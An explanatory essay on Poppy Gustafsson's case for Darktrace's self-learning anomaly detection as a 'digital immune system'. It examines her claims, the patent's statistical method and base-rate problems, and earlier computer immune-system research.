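# Poppy Gustafsson's case for self-learning AI as a digital immune system

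## What did Gustafsson argue, and against what?

Poppy Gustafsson (born 1982) is a British businesswoman who co-founded the cyber-security company Darktrace in Cambridge in 2013 and became its best-known public advocate. She has a mathematics degree from the University of Sheffield, and she qualified as an accountant at Deloitte and worked in finance at the software company Autonomy before becoming Darktrace's chief financial officer. She became co-chief executive in 2016 and sole chief executive in 2020, and listed the company on the London Stock Exchange in 2021. She left in September 2024, shortly before the American private equity firm Thoma Bravo completed its purchase of Darktrace. In October 2024 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, made her investment minister, with a seat in the House of Lords. She resigned in September 2025, reportedly to spend more time with her family (City AM, *Poppy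 Gustafsson resigns as investment minister*), and has since become a trustee of the defence think tank RUSI.

Gustafsson argued that security software should learn what is normal for each organisation and flag departures from it, because a list of past attacks cannot catch a new attack or a disloyal employee. She liked to compare such software to an immune system. She recalled in The Next Web's *Darktrace’s co-CEO on trusting AI to fight cyberattacks on our behalf* (2020) that the idea of an "AI-powered digital immune system" had been "radical" when Darktrace started.

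The technical idea came from other people. Steve Huxter, a Darktrace co-founder and former security adviser to the British government, gave an early account of it in Information Age's *Darktrace applies Bayesian theory to cyber security* (about 2013). He had heard of "clever ideas coming out of Cambridge University" in Bayesian statistics, a way of revising a probability as evidence arrives, and wanted to use them to model normal behaviour on a company's network. He was already calling the usual "locks and walls" approach broken. Darktrace said in its 2016 white paper *Machine Learning* that Bill Fitzgerald, a professor of applied statistics at Cambridge, and Mike Lynch, who had built Autonomy, supervised its founding. Lynch's investment firm reportedly put in between £10 million and £20 million. According to Fortune's *Thoma Bravo closes $5.3 billion Darktrace acquisition* (2024), he also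 put several Autonomy people, including Gustafsson, in top positions at the new company.

Gustafsson's role was to explain the idea to potential buyers. She made nearly all the statements below while she ran the company that sold the product. The interviews they come from contain anecdotes and company figures but no test results.

### Photographs, door rules and the night porter

The methods Gustafsson was comparing are similar to security in an office building. A guard at reception checks each visitor against photographs of known thieves. Traditional antivirus programs rely heavily on signatures, which are like those photographs. A signature is a stored description of a known attack, and the software matches new activity against it. A firewall is more like the building's rules about doors, which apply to everyone: deliveries go to the loading bay, and nobody comes in by the fire exit. It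 passes or blocks network traffic according to rules that somebody has set.

Anomaly detection software flags activity that is improbable given a model of normal behaviour. It works like a night porter who has no photographs of known intruders but has worked in the building long enough to notice when someone from accounts is in the server room at three in the morning. Darktrace calls the learned model a "pattern of life", and for years it sold the software that builds and updates it as Self-Learning AI. Unusual activity can be harmless, so the software can raise false alarms, as the porter would if the accountant had only gone back for a coat.

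A novel attack uses tools or methods that match no existing signature. An insider threat is harm done, by malice or mistake, by someone with legitimate access, such as an accountant who copies the client list for a competitor or sends it to the wrong address.

### The argument, step by step

Gustafsson made her case in interviews, and the fullest version is in Masters of Scale's *Battling cyber attacks and deepfakes with AI*, an episode of an American business podcast. The date matters a little. The quotation site behind CEOInterviews' *Poppy Gustafsson on data security* places these remarks in December 2024, when she was a government minister, but the podcast listing gives 22 February 2024, when she was still running Darktrace. Put in order, with her earlier statements alongside, the argument goes like this:

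1. Attacks will keep being new. In 2019, in TechHQ's *Poppy Gustafsson*, she asked what use firewalls and patching were against "attacks that you've never seen before". In late October 2023 she put it as a slogan, "the novel will become the new normal", in Computer Weekly's *Darktrace CEO Poppy Gustafsson on her AI Safety Summit goals* (2023). By February 2024 she was describing it as the assumption on which the company had set out ten years before.

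2. Defenders should therefore study the business and not the attacker. One way to look at security, she said in February 2024, is to list the known attackers and lock every door and window against them, but something always gets forgotten. Darktrace looks the other way, at the "daily ebb and flow of digital activity" inside the customer's organisation. She had described the same inward turn in about 2022 to the Confederation of British Industry, an employers' body, according to CBI's *Innovative cyber security*.

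3. The defender knows that ground better than the attacker does. This is what she meant in February 2024 by the "home turf advantage": the people inside know the business, its culture and its digital identity better than anyone else.

4. An attack shows up as a change in the organisation's normal activity. Once the software has learned what is normal, she said in the same interview, "you can always spot when it changes". The sign may be one glaring event or a lot of "small crumbs of evidence" that add up.

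5. So nobody has to send out an update when new ransomware appears (ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). Darktrace had about 9,000 customers in February 2024, and she said it did not need to scramble to prepare each of them for the latest strain: "It will just find it."

The first step of her argument is weaker than she made it sound. She told Masters of Scale that "the vast majority" of attacks are novel and unpredictable, but gave no figure. The CBI interviewer, describing the same product, wrote of the "1% of threats" that get through, which suggests that older defences stop nearly everything else. The two statements can both be true, since a firewall can block an attack that nobody has seen before, but there is some tension between them. Her account of the criminal market also fits poorly with the claim that most attacks are novel. She described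 state-built tools leaking to criminal firms, which rent them out at scale and run helplines for their customers. An attack that hundreds of criminals rent is new to its first victims, but after that somebody can write a signature for it unless the attackers keep altering it. She did say in 2019 that malware had begun to adapt its behaviour to stay hidden.

Gustafsson's argument depends only on some new attacks doing enough damage to justify a second kind of defence, even if most attacks are not new. Few people in the field would dispute that some do.

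Her third step has a problem that Darktrace itself had described. In its white paper, Darktrace warned of automated attackers that enter a network once, then listen and learn how to blend in with real devices and users. An intruder that does this well erodes the defender's home advantage. The defender has a head start, but its value depends on how quickly the intruder learns and how much normal activity it can see from its position in the network.

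The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, especially the word "always". Every attack must change something the software measures, by enough to stand out from the normal variation in office activity. If that is true, step five follows, at least for detection, because software that doesn't use a list of attacks has no list to update. But the software can't detect an attack that causes no such change, however accurately it has modelled the business.

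Her interviews include one concrete example of the fourth step. A fraudulent payment request reached Zak Brown, head of the McLaren racing team, through a supplier, and it looked just like the requests he routinely approved. According to the CBI account, Darktrace's software locked the email before he opened it. Signature-based detection would probably miss such an email. But the account omits what made the software flag it, which is the detail of most interest to anyone trying to judge the method.

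### Insiders and imitators

Signatures also fail against insiders, because a disgruntled employee may use no malicious software for them to match. Gustafsson told TechHQ that such attacks are hard to detect because the activity comes from "trusted users" and so passes "below the radar of most detection technologies". She gave at least as much attention to honest mistakes, such as misaddressed emails, lost devices and confidential files sent to insecure home computers. In a later, undated talk quoted by CEOInterviews, she also described employees knowingly uploading large amounts of company data to an outside AI service, a risk she said she had never predicted.

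The company had made bolder claims on this point before she led it. In February 2014, Information Security Buzz reported that Darktrace employees had boasted that their software could have detected Edward Snowden, the contractor who took classified files from the US National Security Agency in 2013. Nobody can rerun that event to check. Gustafsson's claim is more careful because it is mainly about what other tools miss. It doesn't show whether Darktrace's software does better. A difficult case would be an employee who steals only the files he opens every day for his job.

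Gustafsson complained to The Next Web in March 2020 that many competitors claimed to use artificial intelligence when they were actually automating the writing of rules and signatures based on past attacks. Huxter had said much the same about rival "behavioural" products in about 2013, and in 2016 Darktrace called them a "signature-based approach in disguise".

The white paper explains the complaint in technical terms. Many security products use supervised learning. Engineers train the software on past activity that people have labelled malicious or benign, and it classifies each new event by which group the event resembles more. An attack unlike anything in the malicious group can go undetected, and wrong labels corrupt the results. Darktrace uses unsupervised learning, which finds structure in data that nobody has labelled as good or bad. The two methods do differ, but "in disguise" overstates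 the difference, because a trained classifier can detect a new variant that is similar enough to known attacks, which an exact signature cannot do. Gustafsson's objection holds for attacks unlike any earlier one, but becomes weaker the more an attack resembles known ones.

### More moderate than the white paper

In a 2016 white paper, Darktrace wrote that approaches depending on rules and signatures "do not work", and that many older tools "now face extinction". It reasoned that such a defence needs perfect knowledge of all past and future threats, which nobody can have. That is a demanding standard, since a defence can be worth having even if it does not stop every attack. Darktrace concedes elsewhere in the paper that firewalls and similar tools are an important part of a company's defence. A Darktrace data sheet from 2016 or later also presents the product as a complement to existing security.

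Gustafsson consistently presented self-learning AI as an addition to conventional security rather than a replacement for it. In 2019 she called firewalls and patching "important parts of basic cyber hygiene". When the podcast host asked in 2024 whether a customer still needed conventional security alongside Darktrace, she answered, "You need a combination of approaches." Antivirus and firewalls block known attacks at the perimeter. Any attack that gets through has evaded them, so the next line of defence has to work on a different principle.

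This argument is better than the white paper's because it requires only that the two methods miss different things, not that signatures be useless. A second guard with the same photographs adds little, but a porter who ignores photographs may catch someone the guard let in, even if the porter is usually less reliable. She was moderate about older tools but much less so about her own, using phrases like "always" and "it will just find it" that leave no room for a missed attack.

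### From alarm to prevention

Gustafsson told Masters of Scale that Darktrace had gone through three chapters in how it dealt with anomalies. In the first, the software raised an alarm and left the rest to the customer's staff. She said that was not enough, because customers did not need "another alarm bell". In the second, a product called Antigena intervened by itself. In 2019 she was recommending it for nights, weekends and breaks, when no one was watching. Customers needed persuading, so Darktrace let them limit it to times when they were out of the office and extend its powers as they came to trust it, The Next Web reported.

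The third chapter was prevention, which meant finding weak points before anyone attacks them. She contrasted a window left ajar that leads only to the stationery room with an unbolted door that leads to the crown jewels. Darktrace had launched a product called Prevent by about 2022, and was by then working on software to help a business recover after an attack. Prevention is in tension with her second step, because the CBI article describes Prevent as getting "into the mindset of the attacker", the outward view she had told defenders to give up. Combining the two is reasonable, since ranking weak points requires some idea of what an attacker wants. But "study the business rather than the threat" describes how Darktrace detects attacks and no longer covers everything it sells.

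Darktrace has kept renaming its technology since Gustafsson left. In October 2025 it was still selling an "ActiveAI Security Platform", according to ADS Advance's *Darktrace enhances its ActiveAI Security Platform* (2025). On 3 August 2026 Darktrace (2026) announced a "Behavioral Defense Platform", which runs on "Adaptive AI" and builds a "Unique Behavioral Profile" of each customer. The profile is the pattern of life under another name. The platform's name is also old, since in 2014 the start-up was calling itself the world's first "Behavioral Cyber Defense platform". The larger change is that the software now monitors AI agents, programs that act on a company's systems with some independence, as well as people and devices. That extends the insider argument to software, because an agent that goes wrong may also be using access that somebody legitimately gave it.

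Darktrace's position on signatures has moved close to Gustafsson's. In 2016 the company advertised a method that "does not depend on rules or signatures". In 2026, Darktrace's *Secure the modern enterprise in the AI era* defined behavioural defence as learning what is normal and flagging deviations, "rather than relying primarily on known signatures". That page no longer uses the phrase "immune system", but Darktrace's *Adaptive AI*, a product page from August 2026, still uses her slogan, "Novel is the new normal", as a heading.

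## How does software learn a "pattern of life"?

Gustafsson's argument depends on software that can detect when activity in an organisation stops being normal. Such software existed well before Darktrace. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a 2000 paper by the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson, described the early anomaly detectors as "all self-learning" because they learned for themselves how each user or computer behaved. Darktrace's 2016 white paper nevertheless called its product "the world's first truly self-learning cyber defense solution", a claim that depends on what "truly" means.

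*Anomaly Alert System For Cyber Threat Detection* (Dean and Stockdale, 2020), a Darktrace patent, discloses one version of the company's method with all its formulas. Darktrace first filed the invention in Britain in February 2016, and the European Patent Office's *An Anomaly Alert System for Cyber Threat Detection* (2017) lists US patent 10,701,093, dated June 2020, in the same family. The patent does not prove that Darktrace's product runs exactly this method.

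### Measuring rarity

Dean and Stockdale illustrate a pattern of life with a marketing employee in San Francisco. The employee works from about 8.30 to 6, usually exchanges data with the British office between 9.30 and midday, almost never opens the staff time sheets and has no dealings in South-East Asia. A burst of traffic from the employee's computer to Singapore would stand out.

The software needs this description as numbers, which it calculates for each device from the metadata of network traffic, such as which machine contacted which and how much data passed. The measures listed in the patent include the volume of data a device sends and receives in a given period, its connections inside and outside the company, and its failed logins. The inventors admit that all the later steps depend on these measures, since an anomaly detector is "ultimately no better than the features that it analyses".

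For each measure, the software learns a distribution, a curve showing how often each value occurs. When a new value m arrives, the software calculates its tail probability, P(M > m), which is the chance of seeing a higher value under its model of normal behavior. If a laptop has sent more than 200 megabytes in one hour out of every hundred, a reading of 200 megabytes has a tail probability of 0.01. For suspiciously low readings, the software can use the chance of an even lower value.

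Counting past hours works only for values that have come up before. A laptop with a thousand hours on record offers no direct way to tell a one-in-ten-thousand upload from a one-in-a-million upload, since both are bigger than anything it has ever sent. The patent deals in tail probabilities as small as one in ten million. So the inventors turn to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates the chance of events beyond the range of the data, and in particular to a technique called peaks over threshold. The software picks a high threshold u and notes what share of past readings exceeded it. It then fits a standard curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which they exceeded it. The tail probability of a new reading above the threshold is

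P(M > m) = P(M > u) × (1 + ξ(m − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the typical size of the excess and ξ sets how slowly the tail dies away. (At ξ = 0 the last factor becomes e^(−(m − u)/σ).)

This is extrapolation, and the answer depends heavily on ξ. Suppose the laptop's threshold is 200 megabytes, 1% of past hours exceeded it, σ is 50 megabytes, and the laptop now sends 545 megabytes in an hour. The tail probability is about 1 in 100,000 if ξ is zero, but about 1 in 2,000 if ξ is 0.5. The software has to estimate ξ from the largest past readings, of which there are few. Dean and Stockdale suggest discarding some of the very largest, or using an estimator that gives them less weight, so that a few extreme hours don't distort the estimate.

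Data is scarcest at the start. Gray (2024), in *How Darktrace won an email security trial by learning the business*, gave the learning period for Darktrace's email product as "around a week" and conceded that the system may produce some noise or lack precision in that time. A week of hourly readings from one laptop gives 168 points, of which only one or two would lie above a 1% threshold, too few to fit a curve.

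Clustering helps here because the software can group similar devices, such as all the desktops on one part of the network, and fit a single curve to their combined readings. A hundred similar laptops would give it about 168 readings above the threshold in that first week. According to the white paper, Darktrace runs several clustering methods at once to find such groups, and judges each device in the context of others like it. But when readings are pooled, an upload that is odd for one quiet laptop may look ordinary for the group.

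Times of day and locations need different treatment from volumes. Darktrace's *Gaussian constructions on surfaces for anomalous event identification* describes placing each past event on a suitable shape, such as a circle for the time of day or a sphere for locations, and putting a small hump of probability around it. Together, the humps show which times and places are normal, even with only a few past events. On the circle, five minutes before midnight is close to five minutes after.

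### From rare to anomalous

The software next uses Bayes' theorem to convert the tail probability into a probability that anomalous behaviour produced the reading. Let π(A) be the prior probability, before the reading, that behaviour is anomalous, and π(N) = 1 − π(A) the prior probability that it is normal. The theorem also requires the likelihood of a reading this extreme under normal behaviour and under anomalous behaviour. The tail probability is the likelihood under normal behaviour.

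For anomalous behaviour, Dean and Stockdale could have assumed something about attackers, for instance that data thieves usually copy several gigabytes. They refuse to. Their model should be "agnostic as to which type of anomaly is more likely", and they take this to mean that an anomaly is equally likely to exceed any value of m, however large. No ordinary probability distribution behaves like that, since the chance of exceeding a value has to shrink towards zero as the value grows, so they accept what statisticians call an improper one. The constant can then disappear into the priors, which leaves the likelihood for anomalous behaviour at 1 and the formula at

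P(A) = π(A) / [π(N) · P(M > m) + π(A)]

The table shows the result for two readings and two priors.

| Tail probability of the reading | P(A) when π(A) = 0.001 | P(A) when π(A) = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| 0.00001 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The same reading can therefore look almost certain to be anomalous or only about 50% likely to be, depending on the prior. The score also depends on the shape of the tail. With ξ at 0.5, the 545-megabyte upload would score about 0.66 in the middle column instead of 0.99.

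Dean and Stockdale base the prior, π(A), on how many false alarms a customer will tolerate, not on a record of how often attacks happen. They divide the number of false alarms the customer will accept in a day by the number of readings in a day. A customer with 10,000 readings a day who will accept ten false alarms a day gets a π(A) of 0.001, which falls to 0.00001 if the same customer will accept only one false alarm every ten days.

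The patent's method treats a device as anomalous if at least one of its many measures is. If the measures are independent, the combined probability is 1 − ∏(1 − P), where P is the probability for each measure and the product runs over all of them. Two measures that score 0.09 each combine to about 0.17. But measures often move together, since a large upload may raise both the data volume and the number of connections. The method accounts for this with a Gaussian copula, which models how strongly the measures rise and fall together, so that one event doesn't count twice.

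Under this rule, Gustafsson's "small crumbs of evidence" add up slowly, and reaching 0.9 would take about two dozen independent readings at 0.09. The white paper describes recursive Bayesian estimation, which could work faster. The software keeps a running estimate for each device and revises it as new data arrives. The white paper gives no formula, but the patent's can illustrate the method. If the 0.09 from one reading becomes the prior for the next, a second reading with a tail probability of 0.01 raises the estimate to 0.91.

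The patent's rule treats two odd readings as two separate chances that something is wrong, while the recursive rule treats them as evidence of one lasting condition in the device. An intrusion that goes on for days fits the recursive assumption well. An employee who has just changed jobs fits it too, so that employee's device will also climb to 0.91 unless the model of normal adjusts to the new work first.

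The software raises an alert when the combined figure exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold from past data to keep the number of alerts on ordinary activity within the customer's limit. With fifteen independent measures, the threshold is 15/16, or about 0.94, by the patent's approximation. A single reading at 0.99 would therefore trigger an alert, but the pair that came to 0.17 would not. The customer sees a score, which the software can scale from 0 to 100.

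### Unusual and malicious

The only term in the formula that changes from one reading to the next is the tail probability, which depends entirely on the customer's own history. The formula expresses mathematically Gustafsson's advice to study the business and not the threat. Because it contains no information about attackers, the method can react to an attack nobody has described before.

The same assumption limits what the result means. P(A) is the probability of *anomalous* behaviour, which the patent never defines as an attack. A finance department closing its yearly accounts, a new backup service and a thief copying the customer database could all produce the same tail probability and so receive the same score. Accordingly, Dean and Stockdale write that the system flags behaviour outside the pattern "as anomalous, requiring further investigation".

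Gustafsson went further when she told Masters of Scale that if something is not normal for an organisation, the AI "knows that it's a threat". This is wrong on the patent's mathematics, because the software has only established that the activity is rare. She was more careful earlier in the same conversation, when she said the company tended to ask what the outcome of a message would be and whether it "could" be threatening. The white paper also says only that departures from normality "may indicate threat or compromise".

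Darktrace's engineers have treated identifying malicious behaviour as a separate problem from detecting unusual behaviour. In an application filed in February 2019, Woodford, Araiza and colleagues added models trained on cyber threats to estimate whether a chain of unusual behaviour is an attack. Another Darktrace patent, *Cyber threat defense system and method* (2024), describes a classifier that uses the scores from several models to estimate the probability of a security breach. The company applied for that patent in February 2021, three years before Gustafsson's interview. Neither addition would be necessary if abnormality were enough to identify a threat.

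### Rare attacks and frequent alarms

Attacks are rare compared with everything else that happens on a network, which makes the gap between unusual and malicious activity a bigger problem than it may seem.

Suppose the software scores 10,000 devices once a day, and on average one score in a million belongs to a compromised device. Suppose it catches 90% of compromised devices and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. About 10 harmless devices will then set off an alarm every day. Over a hundred days, that makes about 1,000 false alarms and an average of 0.9 real ones, so fewer than 1 alert in 1,000 is real. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1 in 1,000,000 for about half the alerts to be real.

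The 0.99 in the table came from a prior of one in a thousand, which reflected the customer's patience. If the prior is instead the true base rate of compromise in this example, one in a million, the same reading gives a probability of about 0.09. Even that is a high estimate, because it assumes that every compromise would produce a reading at least as extreme.

Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. He imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, a million log entries a day and two intrusions a day, each touching about ten entries. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, the share would drop to about 2%, "by which time no one will care less when the alarm goes off". Improving the detection rate does little to help, because the false alarms far outnumber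 the real ones. Research on the operators of power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people would stop trusting an alarm long before the share fell that low.

Axelsson then compared published test results with his requirement. The anomaly detectors' false-alarm rates were at least ten times too high, while some signature-based detectors came close to meeting it. This comparison is weak evidence about Darktrace because it covered only two anomaly detectors, both from a single 1993 study. Axelsson also called his attack frequencies subjective and said nobody had proved that anomaly detectors could not meet the requirement. He acknowledged that an intruder using a stolen identity might leave far more traces than his model assumed, which would make detection easier. His arithmetic still applies, though, to any detector that looks for something rare, including signature-based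 ones.

Under the patent, the number of false alarms is a setting. A customer can have fewer by raising the reference level, but will then miss more attacks whose traces are faint. A customer who allows ten false alarms a day should expect about that many even in a month without any attack, because the software places the reference level where ten past readings a day would have exceeded it. Taken literally, the white paper therefore overstates the benefit when it says that Darktrace's ranking of alerts works by "simultaneously removing the problem of numerous false positives" that comes with rules.

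Ranking alerts can make false alarms less of a problem. An analyst with a ranked list can start at the top and stop when time runs out, which is far better than facing a thousand identical alarms. If real intrusions tend to rank high, the false alarms below them waste little of the analyst's time. Combining signals can help even more. If an alert requires two independent warnings about the same device, each with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, both will go off by chance only once in a million device-days, the rate needed in the example above. The software would still catch 81% of compromises if each warning independently caught 90% of them.

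Results on real networks are unlikely to be that good, because harmless events are rarely independent. A software rollout can disturb data volumes, connections and logins on the same machine within an hour. The patent also uses a different rule, which counts a device as anomalous when any one measure is anomalous.

*Protecting the experience*, Darktrace's customer story about a hotel and leisure group, reports 3,599 investigations in six months, which produced 320 incidents "indicative of an attack". The software resolved 91% of these by itself and passed 9% to human analysts. That left the analysts about 29 cases, or roughly one a week, which a small team could easily handle. But the figures come from the seller, and they don't show how many of the 320 were real attacks. When software resolves a false alarm by blocking an employee's legitimate work, it reduces the analysts' load even though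 it disrupts the employee.

### More than one kind of learning

Darktrace now describes a product that contains much more than the patent's formula. Darktrace's *ISO/IEC 42001* (2025), which announced a certificate for how the company manages its AI, lists anomaly detection and clustering alongside classifiers, neural networks, and language models, both Darktrace's own and other companies'. Darktrace's *The AI Arsenal* presents supervised learning, unsupervised learning, and language models as parts of one layered design, so the product is not purely unsupervised.

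*Journey of a Threat* (Bali, 2026) follows a single extortion email through the company's email software. The software groups mailboxes with similar habits and calculates more than 1,000 measures for each message, some of which come from language software that looks for signs of phishing or extortion. The measures then go through blocks of logic. A block designed to stop extortion attempts held the email because it scored high for extortion and contained a bitcoin wallet address. Another classifier based an overall anomaly score on how far the email departed from the user's pattern of life.

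In that example, the software relied heavily on knowledge of what extortion looks like, so it was no longer agnostic about types of anomaly. This is a sensible response to the base-rate problem. A wallet address next to a threat is far more common in extortion emails than in ordinary ones, so it helps separate malicious emails from merely unusual ones, which rarity alone can't do. Using such knowledge also brings back some of the study of attackers that Gustafsson said Darktrace did without.

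The company is also looking beyond each customer's own data. In *From One Alert to a Wider Campaign* (November 2026), its threat researchers describe an exploratory method that clusters similar anomalies across many customers. If the same odd behaviour appears at several unrelated companies, one attacker may be behind it. An ordinary software update could produce the same pattern, so an analyst would still have to determine the cause.

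## How far does the immune-system comparison hold?

For years Darktrace sold its detection software as the Enterprise Immune System. Nicole Eagan, then its chief executive, explained the comparison to LSE Business Review in May 2017. Viruses and bacteria attack the human body constantly and keep changing. Skin keeps many of them out, but some of the "nasty stuff still gets inside", where the immune system can deal with it because it understands its "unique sense of self". She said Darktrace's software learns a company's sense of self by analysing 400 features of each user and device.

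In the CBI article on Gustafsson, the interviewer asked readers to picture a business as a living organism that needs a strong immune system to heal and grow. Gustafsson's own biological language was sometimes looser, as when she told Masters of Scale that the software learns an organisation's "unique digital DNA".

The comparison explains the design, but it also makes the design sound more effective than it may be. Immune systems keep most people alive for decades among germs they have never encountered, and a buyer might assume that software built on the same principle works about as well.

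### Detectors made from random strings

The immune-system comparison is nearly twenty years older than Darktrace. In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994), Forrest, Perelson and colleagues used a mechanism from the immune system to detect changes in computer files. Somayaji later described this in *Learning from the Immune System* as the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer.

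The mechanism is negative selection. The body makes T cells, a kind of white blood cell, with randomly varied receptors. While they mature in an organ called the thymus, those that react to the body's own proteins die. The survivors should react only to something foreign. Forrest and colleagues did the same with strings of bits:

1. Cut the data into short strings, which count as "self". In their small example these are 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000.
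2. Generate random strings as candidate detectors, such as 1000, 1100 and 1101.
3. Discard every candidate that matches a self string. Here two strings match if they agree in at least two neighbouring positions. 1000 and 1100 both end in 00, like 0000, so they go. 1101 stays.
4. Keep comparing the surviving detectors with the data. If a virus changes 0000 to 0100, the new string agrees with 1101 in the second and third positions, and the program reports a change.

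The detector contains no description of any attack, yet it matches 8 of the 12 four-bit strings that are not self. No detector that survives step 3 can match the other four. For example, 1000 begins with 10, like the self string 1011, and ends with 000, like the self string 0000. Any detector that matched 1000 would also match one of those self strings, so step 3 would have removed it. Forrest and colleagues recognised that a virus assembled from pieces of self could defeat their method, and suggested cutting the data into different lengths on each machine.

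The method worked in small tests. In one set-up, ten detectors caught a simple virus's changes to a DOS program in all 100 trials. The difficulty was that making detectors required generating many candidates. If P is the chance that two random strings match, D the number of detectors wanted and S the number of self strings, the method must generate about D/(1 − P)^S candidates. It needed about 35,000 to produce 46 detectors for 128 self strings of 32 bits each, which is only half a kilobyte of data. Those detectors caught a random change to one string 84% of the time. Doubling the data would raise the number of candidates to about 24 million, unless the designers made the matching rule stricter, which would reduce what each detector could catch.

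People and running programs keep changing, unlike files, which can stay the same for years. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues therefore redefined self as normal behaviour, which is much closer to Darktrace's pattern of life. They recorded system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, such as opening or reading a file. For each call, their software noted which calls normally came one place later, two places later and so on. It then checked new activity and counted the combinations missing from this record.

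The researchers sent 112 varied test messages through a mail program called sendmail. It made more than 1.5 million calls, but the record of normal behaviour had only about 1,500 entries. In successful attacks on sendmail and a printing program, between 0.3% and 4.2% of the combinations were new when the software looked at six calls at a time. The figure was 1.8% for a configuration fault in which two mailboxes kept forwarding mail to each other, which can slow a machine down but is not an attack. That was higher than for two of the four attacks, so more unusual behaviour was not always more likely to be malicious.

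The experiment could not measure false alarms on ordinary mail because Forrest and colleagues had added every new combination from their normal messages to the record. They also expected to miss an intruder using someone else's account.

In *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers* (1994), Kephart, then at IBM, concluded that telling self from non-self was not enough to protect a computer. He thought "self" was a poor guide when the owner keeps installing new programs. The body can reject almost anything unfamiliar because this seldom does harm, apart from modern exceptions such as transplants, but a company that rejects legitimate software may lose days of work.

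In his design, an unexplained change only raised suspicion. If a scan found no known virus, the software ran decoy programs that a hidden virus might infect. It then extracted a signature from the infected decoys, choosing a byte sequence unlikely to occur in ordinary programs. IBM's laboratory used these methods to capture more than 2,000 viruses and extract signatures for about 1,500, with one human expert working half-time. Customers still received the results as an update. *Biologically Inspired Defenses Against Computer Viruses* (Kephart, 1995) described the full immune system as a prototype.

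IBM's "immune system" therefore largely automated the writing of signatures. The biological name fits that method as well as it fits Darktrace's software, although Gustafsson dismissed automated signature-writing in 2020 as a legacy approach.

### Memory, microbes and damage

The comparison works best for how each system learns to recognise what is normal. The thymus removes immune cells that would attack the body, and Darktrace's software learns what an organisation normally does so that it can leave that activity alone. Neither needs a list of known threats to do this. However, the thymus does most of its work before puberty and then shrinks, while Darktrace has to keep updating its model because companies keep hiring people and changing their software. Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest (1997), in *Principles of a Computer Immune System*, warned that a system that adapts this way is vulnerable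 to "training" by malicious users. For example, a thief could copy slightly more data each week until large transfers looked normal.

The comparison can cover insiders, even though an employee is part of the organisation, because the immune system also attacks the body's own cells when a virus has infected them. Cells display fragments of the proteins inside them, and passing white blood cells can detect a viral fragment. Somayaji and colleagues described this as identity based on behaviour. An employee who starts copying the client database is like an infected cell in this respect, and so is an account that a criminal has taken over. The likeness fails if the employee steals without doing anything unusual.

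Immune memory fits the metaphor less well. After an infection, the body keeps cells adapted to that particular germ and can often clear it next time before any symptoms appear. Vaccines create the same protection without the illness. Both depend on a record of a past or imitated attack, much as signatures do. In 1996 Forrest and colleagues suggested adding signatures to a computer immune system as "memory cells". A body without immune memory would have to fight every old infection as if it were new, so the comparison gives little reason to do without signatures. Gustafsson's advice to use "a combination of approaches" fits the biology better than Darktrace's 2016 attack on signatures did.

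The body also inherits some knowledge of pathogens through evolution, so it doesn't have to learn everything from its own cells. Greensmith, Whitbrook and Aickelin (2010), in *Artificial Immune Systems*, describe how innate immunity, the part present from birth, recognises molecules that many bacteria share. The nearest equivalent in software is a classifier trained on the common features of attacks, such as the one that scored an email for extortion in Darktrace's example. Adding such classifiers has made Darktrace's product more like an immune system.

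Immunologists have their own doubts about self and non-self. Greensmith and colleagues point out that gut bacteria are foreign but normally provoke no attack, while pollen is harmless but can cause an allergy. In 1994 the immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed another explanation, which became known as the danger model. A cell that dies unexpectedly releases danger signals. Dendritic cells, which collect debris from damaged tissue, detect these signals and activate T cells against whatever they found there. Signals from cells that die in the normal, orderly way help the body tolerate what is nearby. On this account, damage triggers the response, rather than foreignness alone. As of 2010, immunologists had been slow to accept the model, partly for lack of experimental evidence, and nobody had found a single danger signal.

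In *Danger Theory*, Aickelin, Bentley and colleagues (2003) proposed basing intrusion detection on Matzinger's danger model. They observed that most non-self is harmless, while some self, such as an insider, does damage. Their system would connect ambiguous events, such as a scan for weak points, with signs of actual harm, such as a failing server. They reported no test results, but argued that the system could work even if immunologists rejected the danger model.

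Gustafsson came close to this idea when the Masters of Scale host asked how anyone could know that a person on a video call was real. She said Darktrace tries to look for "the outcome rather than motive". It examines what the message would get somebody to do, instead of authenticating the image. In Matzinger's model danger signals follow damage, whereas Gustafsson wanted to stop the payment before anybody made it. One of her tests was whether the requested behaviour was unusual for the person or organisation, which is again a comparison with self.

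Information theft fits neither model well. Copying a confidential file leaves the original intact and may cause no visible damage until a competitor uses the information. Somayaji and colleagues considered this probably the most important limitation of the analogy, because immune systems evolved for survival and do not protect secrets.

### Antibodies and Antigena

An immune system fights intruders as well as detecting them. Antibodies bind to intruders and help neutralise them, and killer T cells destroy infected cells. Darktrace's counterpart is Antigena, its autonomous response software, launched in 2016. According to Ingenia's *Darktrace, an immune system for computers*, Antigena acts when threatening activity passes a certain level of severity. It enforces the affected user's or device's pattern of life, for instance by interrupting particular connections or temporarily freezing some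 of a user's privileges.

If the computer of the marketing employee in San Francisco suddenly sent data to Singapore, a conventional quarantine would cut the computer off altogether. Antigena could block the Singapore connection and leave the employee's usual exchanges with the British office running. A later Darktrace white paper, *Darktrace Immune System*, contrasts this "surgical" method with "broad-brushed quarantines" that cause more disruption.

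Darktrace was right to depart from biology here. A company may have only one payroll server, whereas the body, as Kephart noted, can kill an infected cell because it has plenty of others.

The limited response also makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. Let p be the probability that an activity is an attack, D the damage an intervention would prevent and C the harm from interrupting legitimate work. Intervening is worthwhile on average if pD is greater than (1 − p)C. If p is 0.09, D must be about ten times C. Blocking one connection instead of the whole computer lowers C, so the software can act earlier. This matters because ransomware can spread faster than staff can respond. Gustafsson claimed only that a customer might lose "a few files" at this stage but not "a whole bunch of data".

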